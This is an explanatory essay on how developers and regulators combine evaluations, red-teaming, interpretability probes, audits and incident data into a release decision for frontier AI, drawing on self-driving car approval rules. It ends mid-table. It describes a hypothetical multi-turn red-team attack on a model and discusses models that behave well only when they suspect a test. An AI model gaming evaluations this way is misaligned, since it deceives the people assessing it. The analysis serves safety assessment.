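# How to combine different kinds of safety evidence into one deployment decision for advanced AI

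## The decision and the evidence it rests on

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and outside specialists and governments now do some of the testing too. The results take different forms: a test score, a description of one bad failure, a reading taken from inside the model, a report on how the company manages risk. Somebody then has to turn all of it into one deployment decision, the choice to release the system, release it with restrictions, delay it or withdraw it. There is no agreed way to do this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists combining evidence from different sources among the unsolved problems of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Regulators of self-driving cars have a similar problem and a more developed method, so cars are a useful example.

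Suppose a company has trained a new language model and plans to launch it next week. The model refused all 520 harmful requests in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). A red team (people who try to make a model behave harmfully) then spent two weeks testing it and found one serious failure. When the testers spread a request over a long conversation, the model gave usable instructions for disabling a water utility's control system. The company's interpretability researchers (who study a model's internal workings) also ran a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of deception. The reading was higher than for models they trust and lower than for a model they had trained to deceive.

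### The options

A developer has options between full deployment and cancellation. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, a developer may proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must keep the model off the market, restrict its release, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. A developer can restrict release by serving the model only to vetted users and admitting more as monitoring data arrive, by writing limits on use into the licence, or by keeping the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) off the public internet.

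In the example, the company might launch only to vetted customers and cap the length of conversations. Or it might delay the launch while its engineers fix the weakness and the red team tests the model again. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to learn or repair something. The model may also stay in use during the delay. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make those internal decisions.

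A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. Once others have downloaded the parameters, no one can recall them, so publishing them requires stronger evidence of safety than selling access to the model.

### Evidence about cars

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task under defined conditions. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for these systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, have their safety management audited, and keep monitoring vehicles in use. DGITM's *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a guide from the French transport ministry, covers the same five sources of evidence and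 describes the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of test.

Simulation lets assessors test the system in a very large number of situations, including some that nobody could stage safely. But simulations may not be realistic, so engineers have to run some of the same situations physically and compare the results. On a test track, the real vehicle meets staged, repeatable hazards, such as another car cutting in. But track tests are slow and expensive, the layout of the site limits what testers can try, and the pedestrians are dummies. Road tests put the vehicle into real traffic, where testers notice things that the other methods represent badly, such as sensors performing poorly in rain. However, testers cannot create a particular situation on demand or repeat it exactly, and the public shares the risk.

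An audit examines the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. Auditors check whether the company has found the relevant hazards, designed against them, and set up processes (its safety management system) to manage safety over the vehicle's whole life. They also check whether the other sources of evidence complement one another and together cover enough situations. In-service monitoring collects safety data while the vehicle is in public use. These data show whether the vehicle stays safe, and engineers can turn the recorded events into new test scenarios. DGITM does not treat any single source as enough to establish safety.

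### Evidence about AI models

Assessors of AI models also have five main sources of evidence. One is evaluations, which are prepared tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are benchmarks. In others, testers give the model long practical tasks or measure how much it helps a volunteer do something dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a measure of capability is not a measure of risk. They add that testers may give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than users will, in which case the score understates what the model can do.

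Red-teamers want to know whether a determined person can make the model do harm at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that one reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, but when that output is rare, even many clean results are almost no evidence that the model can't produce it.

Interpretability findings are evidence about why a model behaves as it does. One model may refuse harmful requests because training has made it reliably unwilling, while another may refuse because it has detected that it is being tested. Their behavior looks the same, and a probe might tell them apart. However, the probe might instead be detecting something unrelated to deception, which is the problem with the unclear reading in the example.

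Developer audits, the subject of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), are third-party assessments of a company's safety and security practices. An auditor can find out whether the people who produced the other evidence worked carefully, and whether the company can maintain the safeguards it has promised. Lack of independence is a known weakness. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits called "external", the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and may have been able to veto publication of bad results.

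Incident records cover harms that have already happened, so for an unreleased model they can only come from earlier or similar models. They are also incomplete, because the main public databases depend on voluntary reports.

Lined up by the question that each helps to answer, the sources for cars and for models match only in part:

| Question | Self-driving car | General AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation find and control its own hazards? | Process audit | Developer audit |
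| How does the system behave across many prepared situations? | Simulation | Evaluations |
| How does it behave when someone sets out to make it fail? | Track test with staged hazards | Red-teaming |
| How does it behave in real surroundings, before full release? | Road test | No settled equivalent; a small trial release comes closest |
| What inside the system produces the behaviour? | Review of the design, as part of the audit | Interpretability findings |
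| What harm occurs in use? | In-service monitoring | Incident records |

### Where the comparison breaks

A car's automated driving system (ADS) has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A system for dry motorways need not handle a village street in snow. Because the domain is bounded, assessors can ask what share of the relevant situations their tests have covered. Nobody can calculate that share for a general model, because people use the same model to write software, draft letters and talk through a divorce, and it can do more once somebody connects it to other tools. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend heavily on prompts and the software around them. Some users are also hostile and deliberately search for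 weaknesses, unlike hazards such as rain.

For cars, the UN rules also set a benchmark by requiring an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver. This benchmark is imprecise because "human driving" means different things on a motorway and in a city centre. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares two earlier sets of rules, UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426. Both take human performance as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the operational design domain.

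Still, an imprecise standard is better than none. Developers compare models' test scores with human scores, and a competent chemist is a fair comparison for a chemistry question. But no person is a fair comparison for a system that answers millions of people at once on every subject. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* instead define risk tiers, mainly by a model's capabilities, and must provide their own justification for how those tiers show that a risk is acceptable.

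### Why an average will not do

Scoring each source and taking the mean would not give a meaningful result, because the three sources don't measure the same quantity. The benchmark result is about how often the model gives harmful answers to a certain set of requests, the red-team result is about what the model can be brought to do, and the probe reading is about what lies behind its behaviour. In the example, the scores might be 100% for the benchmark, 0% for the red-teaming and 50% for the probe. Their mean would be 50%, but there is nothing that this percentage would measure.

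The sources also cover different conditions. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary chat, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Regardless, a clean result on one kind of prompt does not set an upper limit on the rate of harm for another kind, unless there is some reason to think the model treats the two alike.

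Several evidence sources can also be wrong together because of one fault or behaviour, which is called a shared failure. Suppose that each of three tests would miss an unacceptably risky model one time in ten. All three would miss it one time in a thousand if their misses were independent, but one time in ten if every miss had the same cause, in which case the second and third tests add nothing. With cars, this could happen when engineers build the simulations and the track tests from one library of scenarios that omits the dangerous one. With AI models, an obvious candidate is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass both the benchmark and the red-teaming. Kaur argues that if one such strategy governs all the model's responses, no number of tests can yield more information than passes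 through that single bottleneck.

An average also lets strong results in one area offset weak results in another. This is sometimes reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle that a risk may be acceptable if the organisation has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A decision-maker who wants to rule out such offsetting can use a gate, which is a requirement the system must pass regardless of the other evidence. Ziosi and colleagues think it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole frontier AI model unacceptable. The case for a gate is strongest where a single failure could do enormous damage, because another thousand refused prompts would not make the water-utility conversation less dangerous.

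An argument can replace the average, with each source supporting the claim it is fit to support. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UN's draft rules on automated driving already required one from manufacturers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

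### Two pieces of arithmetic

Some of the weighing can be done in numbers, and two simple calculations cover much of it. One is for changing a degree of belief when a new result comes in. It works with odds: a 20% chance that a model is unacceptably risky, against an 80% chance that it is not, gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a result is how probable that result is if the system is unacceptably risky, divided by how probable it is if the risk is acceptable. The rule is then

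new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 raises the odds of unacceptable risk and a ratio below 1 lowers them. With invented figures, the company's three results might work out like this:

| Result | Probability if risk is unacceptable | Probability if risk is acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Clean benchmark | 76% | 95% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
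| One serious red-team failure | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.20 |
| Unclear probe reading | 36% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.44 |

Odds of 1.44 correspond to a probability of 1.44 / 2.44, or 59%. The red team's result accounts for nearly all of the change in the odds. The probe reading hardly changes them, because an acceptable model is almost as likely to produce such a reading as an unacceptable one. Whether 59% rules out a release depends on the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk or performance, set in advance, that the evidence must show the model meets.

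Multiplying this way is valid only if "unacceptably risky" means the same thing in every row and the results are independent of one another given the true level of risk. A shared failure violates the second condition.

The likelihood ratio for a clean benchmark depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculated it for 520 prompts with no harmful answers. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is barely evidence.

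The other calculation, the rule of three, puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate of a harmful event that has not occurred in *n* independent trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs the rule with a warning to check, before interpreting "zero events", how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

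For the company's 520 clean prompts, the bound is 3/520, or a little under 0.6%. If users sent the launched model a million requests of the same kind, the benchmark result would be compatible with more than 5,000 harmful answers. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and 520 prompts reworded from twenty templates provide less evidence than 520 written separately.

The company also cannot add the red team's discovery to the benchmark results and report one harmful answer in 521, because the benchmark prompts were fixed in advance, whereas the red team kept changing its approach until something worked. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as a single trial if the expert bases each prompt on the previous answer.

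## How vehicle regulators combine audits, simulation, track tests and road data

Vehicle regulators need evidence such as hazard analyses and simulations because a manufacturer cannot drive a self-driving car nearly far enough before launch to show from its road record alone that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

### Why road mileage is not enough

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.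 If the fleet really caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers.

The EU has a figure of its own, in deaths per hour. In a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the Commission suggests an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives

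3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30,000,000 hours without a death.

The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each operated ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to complete the roughly 30 million hours without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below one per 10 million hours. A single death during the trial would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, because the upper bound on the rate after *n* hours is about 4.74/*n* with one death, compared with 3/*n* with none.

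A car twice as safe as the criterion requires would probably fail such a trial. A system that just meets the criterion, with a true death rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. The chance is 22% at half that rate and 74% at a tenth of it.

The calculation also applies only if the system stays the same. Manufacturers change their software often, and the old version's miles count for the new version only if somebody can show that the changes don't affect safety. Miles on dry suburban roads are also weak evidence of how a system will drive in a snowy city. Minor crashes happen more often than fatal ones, so road data can be informative about them sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before launch, and that developers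 and regulators would need other methods as well.

### Approval in the EU, step by step

Regulation 2022/1426 sets out a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles without decades of test driving. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer applies to a national type-approval authority, which approves a type of vehicle instead of inspecting each one. A testing body called a technical service may do much of the work on the authority's behalf.

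The authority cannot approve the vehicle unless the manufacturer holds a valid certificate for its safety management system. To get one, the company must show that it has effective processes for designing, testing and releasing the driving system and for tracking failures, and that its staff follow them. It also needs processes for collecting data on incidents and for updating vehicles already on the road. It must arrange periodic independent audits of all these processes, for example every two years. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not fix immediately. A company that loses its certificate may lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

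In its documentation, the manufacturer describes the system's operational design domain, functions and sensors, and what the vehicle does when it reaches the limits of that domain. The manufacturer also states that the system is free from unreasonable risk and supplies test results with their uncertainties. The most confidential analysis stays at the company, where assessors can inspect it.

The manufacturer also sets its own acceptance criteria. It must consider accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology, where available. The 10⁻⁷ figure is therefore only a suggestion, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that doing so leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

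The documents must include a hazard analysis, which covers what could go wrong and how the system would respond. The authority expects the analysts to start from possible accidents, such as hitting a cyclist at a junction, and look for the failures that could cause them. It also expects them to start from faults, such as a blinded camera, and trace the consequences. The analysis must cover eight subjects, including failures of the driving system, situations the system misreads even though nothing has broken, foreseeable misuse, cyberattacks, and loss of the connection to a remote operator.

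**Spot checks of the argument.** The authority's assessors sample the safety argument because the file is too large to verify line by line. They check that the argument is "understandable and logical", that the manufacturer has built what the argument describes, and that its test plans were good enough to demonstrate safety and were carried out in full. They can miss errors in the parts they don't sample, but they can choose to check the claims on which the most depends.

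The authority then orders tests to check specific points from its assessment. The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the authority chooses combinations of speed, target, road curvature and other conditions, which makes it harder for the company to tune the car to a known course. The authority also runs a minimum set of tests, leaving out only those outside the vehicle's domain. These include keeping in lane for at least five minutes, responding to cars and motorcycles that cut in, and avoiding a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. Testers also send false signals to individual components to imitate internal faults, and they observe the vehicle in real traffic.

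Some of these tests have numerical limits. Suppose another car cuts in while the automated car is closing on it at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The regulation allows the automated car 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then assumes that it slows by 6 metres per second every second. It must avoid the collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

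0.1 + 0.3/2 + 13.9/(2 × 6) ≈ 1.41 seconds,

provided that the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If there is less time than that, the regulation accepts that the automated car may not be able to avoid the collision.

The results must also agree with the manufacturer's description of the system and with its hazard analysis. If the car swerves where the manufacturer predicted it would brake, assessors have less reason to trust these documents about untested situations, even if the car avoids every collision.

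The model report for the assessment has sections for the document review, the tests in normal operation and the tests with faults, and the safety management certificate is attached. An entry near the end is called "Final judgement on the safety assessment outcome". The regulation contains no formula for reaching this judgement. Once the authority is satisfied with the audit and the assessment, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for putting the vehicle into service. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

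The procedure therefore mixes gates with judgements, often within one step:

| Step | Fixed requirement | What the authority judges |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | A valid certificate | Whether the company's processes are effective and its staff follow them |
| Documentation | All required parts, including a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risk | Whether the documents support that statement |
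| Hazard analysis | Coverage of eight listed subjects | Whether the analysts applied their methods properly |
| Spot checks | Assessors must carry them out | Whether the argument is logical and matches the vehicle |
| Physical tests | A minimum set, with performance requirements | Which conditions to test and which scenarios to add |
| Simulation | May not be the only basis for approval | Which uses of the tool are credible |
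| Final judgement | None beyond those above | Whether the whole body of evidence shows acceptable risk |

A good test result can't make up for a missing certificate. But whether a company gets the certificate depends on an auditor's opinion of its processes, so the requirement is only as strict as the auditor. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring auditors to have demonstrated competence in the relevant safety standards.

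### Overall risk and risk in each scenario

The manufacturer must show that putting the system into service will not raise risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

Suppose that, over a certain amount of driving, vans with human drivers have eight serious crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead and two in which they turn across a cyclist. Over the same amount of driving, automated vans hit the vehicle ahead three times and turn across a cyclist four times. The automated vans meet the overall criterion because their total is seven crashes instead of ten, but they fail the criterion for turning across cyclists because they have twice as many of those crashes. Without the separate criterion, the manufacturer could offset harm to cyclists with benefits to people in cars.

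Road data are even less able to show that a vehicle meets the scenario criterion than the overall one. If one scenario accounts for 1% of deaths, and the acceptable overall rate is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the share for that scenario is 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating it directly would take three billion hours without such a death, so assessors have to rely on simulation and track tests. Each criterion can also reveal problems that the other misses. For example, a manufacturer might pass every scenario it has listed and still have a poor overall record because its list was incomplete.

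### When a simulation counts as evidence

Because so much depends on simulation, the regulation has a separate procedure for deciding whether to believe it. The manufacturer must establish the credibility of its simulation tools on five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces the data it is meant to match.
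- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the operational design domain and the assessment.

Engineers assess a simulation's accuracy by comparing simulated and physical runs on measurements such as position, speed and the moment braking starts. They also vary the inputs to find which affect the results most. Then they estimate the uncertainty in the input data and in the model's parameters and structure, and calculate how it affects the final result. If the result is very uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. For example, suppose the simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian. If comparisons with track tests show errors of up to 1 metre, the car still has half a metre to spare, but if the errors reach 2 metres, the simulation does not show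 that the car would have stopped in time.

The outcome is an "envelope", the regulation's term for the range of uses for which a simulator counts as credible. A simulator might be credible for cut-ins on dry motorways but not for pedestrians at night. An envelope is more useful than a single credibility score because it shows assessors which of the manufacturer's simulated results they can use.

Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, even if the simulation is credible, and the authority must carry out or witness at least the minimum physical tests. One reason for such a rule is that the people who build the simulator and the people who build the driving system may share a mistaken belief, for instance about how wet asphalt reflects headlights, and every simulated run would then repeat the mistake. A few physical tests could expose it, but only if somebody tests on wet asphalt at night.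 The authority's freedom to pick the conditions therefore matters at least as much as the number of tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation, and the current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026, includes the changes. Most of them concern automated valet parking, the first use for which the EU is lifting the cap of 1,500 registrations. The amendment adds tests for valet parking, limits the speed to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with anyone or anything that crosses or cuts into its path. This rule is stricter than the 1.41-second limit above, but it is feasible at parking speeds. The amendment also widens the manufacturer's duty to ensure that suppliers and service providers manage safety properly. It leaves unchanged the certificate, the two risk criteria, the credibility assessment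 and the ban on approval by simulation alone.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel instruments because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member of the 1998 agreement then begins its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and may decline with a written explanation.

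Neither adoption brings the rules into force immediately. Under the treaty notice for Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation's text consists of the main draft and a set of amendments from June. Most of those amendments were editorial, but some changed the requirements for fallback and data recording.

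The UN rules use the same kinds of evidence as the EU regulation but give the written argument a bigger role. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules require the manufacturer to show in its safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and they do not prescribe fixed test procedures. A type-approval authority reviews the case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the Global Technical Regulation. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

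The rules still require simulation, track tests and road tests, which the drafters call a multi-pillar approach. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the March 2026 draft, adds that authorities would evaluate whether each test environment was suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The rules set no overall numerical pass mark. No number of kilometres or simulated scenarios is enough by itself, and the assessor has to decide whether the evidence supports the claims.

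### Confirmatory tests

Assessors can check the manufacturer's evidence by running their own tests, which the UN rules call confirmatory testing. During the drafting of guidance on the rules, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose these tests, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. The assessor derives scenarios from the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be virtual, and the scenarios may lie inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. Scenarios outside the domain are worth testing because a car that works only in dry weather will eventually encounter rain and must detect it.

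SAE, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers, proposed further wording in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would let an assessor name a situation missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that another would have the guidance state that confirmatory testing verifies the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, except for real-world tests that nobody can replicate exactly.

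Checking a simulation's accuracy takes far fewer tests than demonstrating a vehicle's safety. If a manufacturer submits 10,000 simulated results, the assessor can repeat a random sample instead of all of them. If the assessor repeats 20 and they all match, as many as 14% of the 10,000 could still be wrong at 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 matching results. An assessor who deliberately picks the most dangerous or doubtful scenarios may find more errors with 20 tests, but the bound applies only to random samples. Confirmatory testing also cannot check scenarios that neither the manufacturer nor the assessor has thought of, which is why SAE's proposal on missing situations matters.

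### Using road data after approval

Monitoring fills some of the gaps. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that happens while the system is driving and causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag or does damage above a certain threshold. It must report some other problems, such as operating outside the design domain, within a month. Each year, it must also show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with the assessment made before launch. Assessors can thus use road data to check the earlier evidence. If a simulator predicted one emergency stop per thousand hours and the fleet makes five, they have reason to doubt the simulator's other predictions too.

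The UN rules also require vehicles to record safety-relevant data, and researchers are looking for measurements that give a warning before anyone is hurt. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reports tests of such indicators on SHRP2, a set of recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, separating crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883. This means a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Close following is far more common than fatal crashes, so these indicators could make road data informative much sooner than deaths can. But automated cars may crash in different ways from people, and a small distance to the car ahead may indicate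 a different level of risk for a system that reacts faster.

### "Competent and careful" without a number

The most obvious gap in the UN rules is that they give no way to measure their central standard, a "competent and careful" driver. The phrase does not specify how quickly such a driver would react to a child running into the road, or how many crashes they would have in a million kilometres.

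Whether an automated car is judged safe enough can depend on which drivers it is compared with. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations, whose drivers include drunk, tired and distracted people. Suppose all drivers together have ten serious crashes per unit of driving, and careless drivers cause half of them while doing a tenth of the driving. Careful drivers then have five crashes in nine-tenths of a unit, or about 5.6 per unit. An automated car with eight crashes per unit would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones. Applying the UN standard with crash data would require separating careful drivers from careless ones, which crash records don't always allow.

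The Scottish Law Commission, a law-reform body, weighed three possible standards for self-driving vehicles in British law: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and safer than the average driver. Its report also discussed the view that all three were too low and the demand that standards be measurable. Without a measure, each manufacturer can define a careful driver in the way that suits its own car, and an authority that wants to refuse approval has no agreed figure to cite.

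There is a reasonable case for leaving the standard open. Careful driving differs between countries and kinds of road, so one fixed figure could be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. It could also go out of date, and manufacturers may design for a published test at the expense of hazards it leaves out. Draft guidance from July 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. They may use a model of a reference driver, compare behaviours, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than the others.

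This flexibility is easier to defend in the choice of methods than in the level of safety required. Regulators could let manufacturers choose how to model a careful driver but set some assumptions for common hazards, such as reaction time and braking strength. The EU's rule for cut-ins already works this way, and the manufacturer has to justify the rest. Some countries may add such details themselves. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that her country's regulation would build on the global draft with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

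### The unfinished parts

The guidance that assessors will rely on is not final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the working group sent a revised version to the main forum in September 2026, for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore enter into force about two months before its official guidance is adopted. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

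In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. These gaps are a serious weakness in a system that relies on argument, because assessors in different countries may fill them differently. The forum has set up workshops on implementation, and a second drafting group is due to propose amendments by January 2029.

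In October 2026, Japan raised a more fundamental problem with end-to-end systems, which some manufacturers now use. In these systems, a single AI model does the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan said it is hard to see how such a model makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour and find the root cause of an accident. A traditional hazard analysis traces a fault from one component to the next. An end-to-end model may have few separate components to trace, so the safety argument has to rely more on testing and monitoring. Japan proposed to identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

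### How Waymo approves a software release

A manufacturer faces the same problem as the authority every time it changes its software. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described its approach in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The company treats approval as an assessment of the remaining risk in a release candidate, a new software version it is considering for use.

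Waymo applies several separate acceptance criteria. Some concern the engineering behind the release, such as system safety and cybersecurity, while others concern how the car behaves. Collision avoidance testing, for instance, puts the software into dangerous situations, many of them started by another road user, to see whether it responds well enough. Predicted collision risk is an estimate of how often and how badly the fleet will crash across the driving it is expected to do.

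These criteria can give conflicting results. A new version that brakes harder might avoid more staged collisions but get hit from behind more often in ordinary traffic. A test of emergencies alone would show only the improvement. Predicted collision risk would include both effects, but a rare, severe failure could go unnoticed among thousands of minor bumps. Keeping the criteria separate lets reviewers see each problem.

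Waymo combines the criteria through a formal review instead of a single score. The reviewers consider the results together and decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable, much as an EU authority does in its final judgement. Unlike the authority, Waymo is judging its own product and has a commercial interest in releasing it. According to the paper, the method depends on sound safety management around it. Other companies can adopt the criteria, and outsiders can use them to look for gaps in a developer's reasoning. But to check Waymo's decision on a particular release, outsiders would need the test results and thresholds behind it.

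## How frontier AI developers decide on release now

The largest AI developers approve their own products, as Waymo does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards before release. All three set capability thresholds and assign somebody to decide, but none includes a formula for combining the evidence. Senior staff read written reports and use their judgement.

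### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It covers four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended), and AI that automates research.

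Some of the thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic will treat the one for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, then a year at double the pace brings two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold depends on the overall pace, so Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools sped up research while other sources of progress dwindled.

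Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts set out the results of capability and alignment evaluations, the safeguards in place and any other relevant evidence. For each danger, they assess the risk that remains after safeguards. They then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Other staff criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

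They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks.

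Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

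Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it may still pause but has not promised to.

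**From evidence to a rating.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed. Four lines of evidence support that second claim:

| Line of evidence | How likely it makes hidden, pervasive misalignment |
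|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
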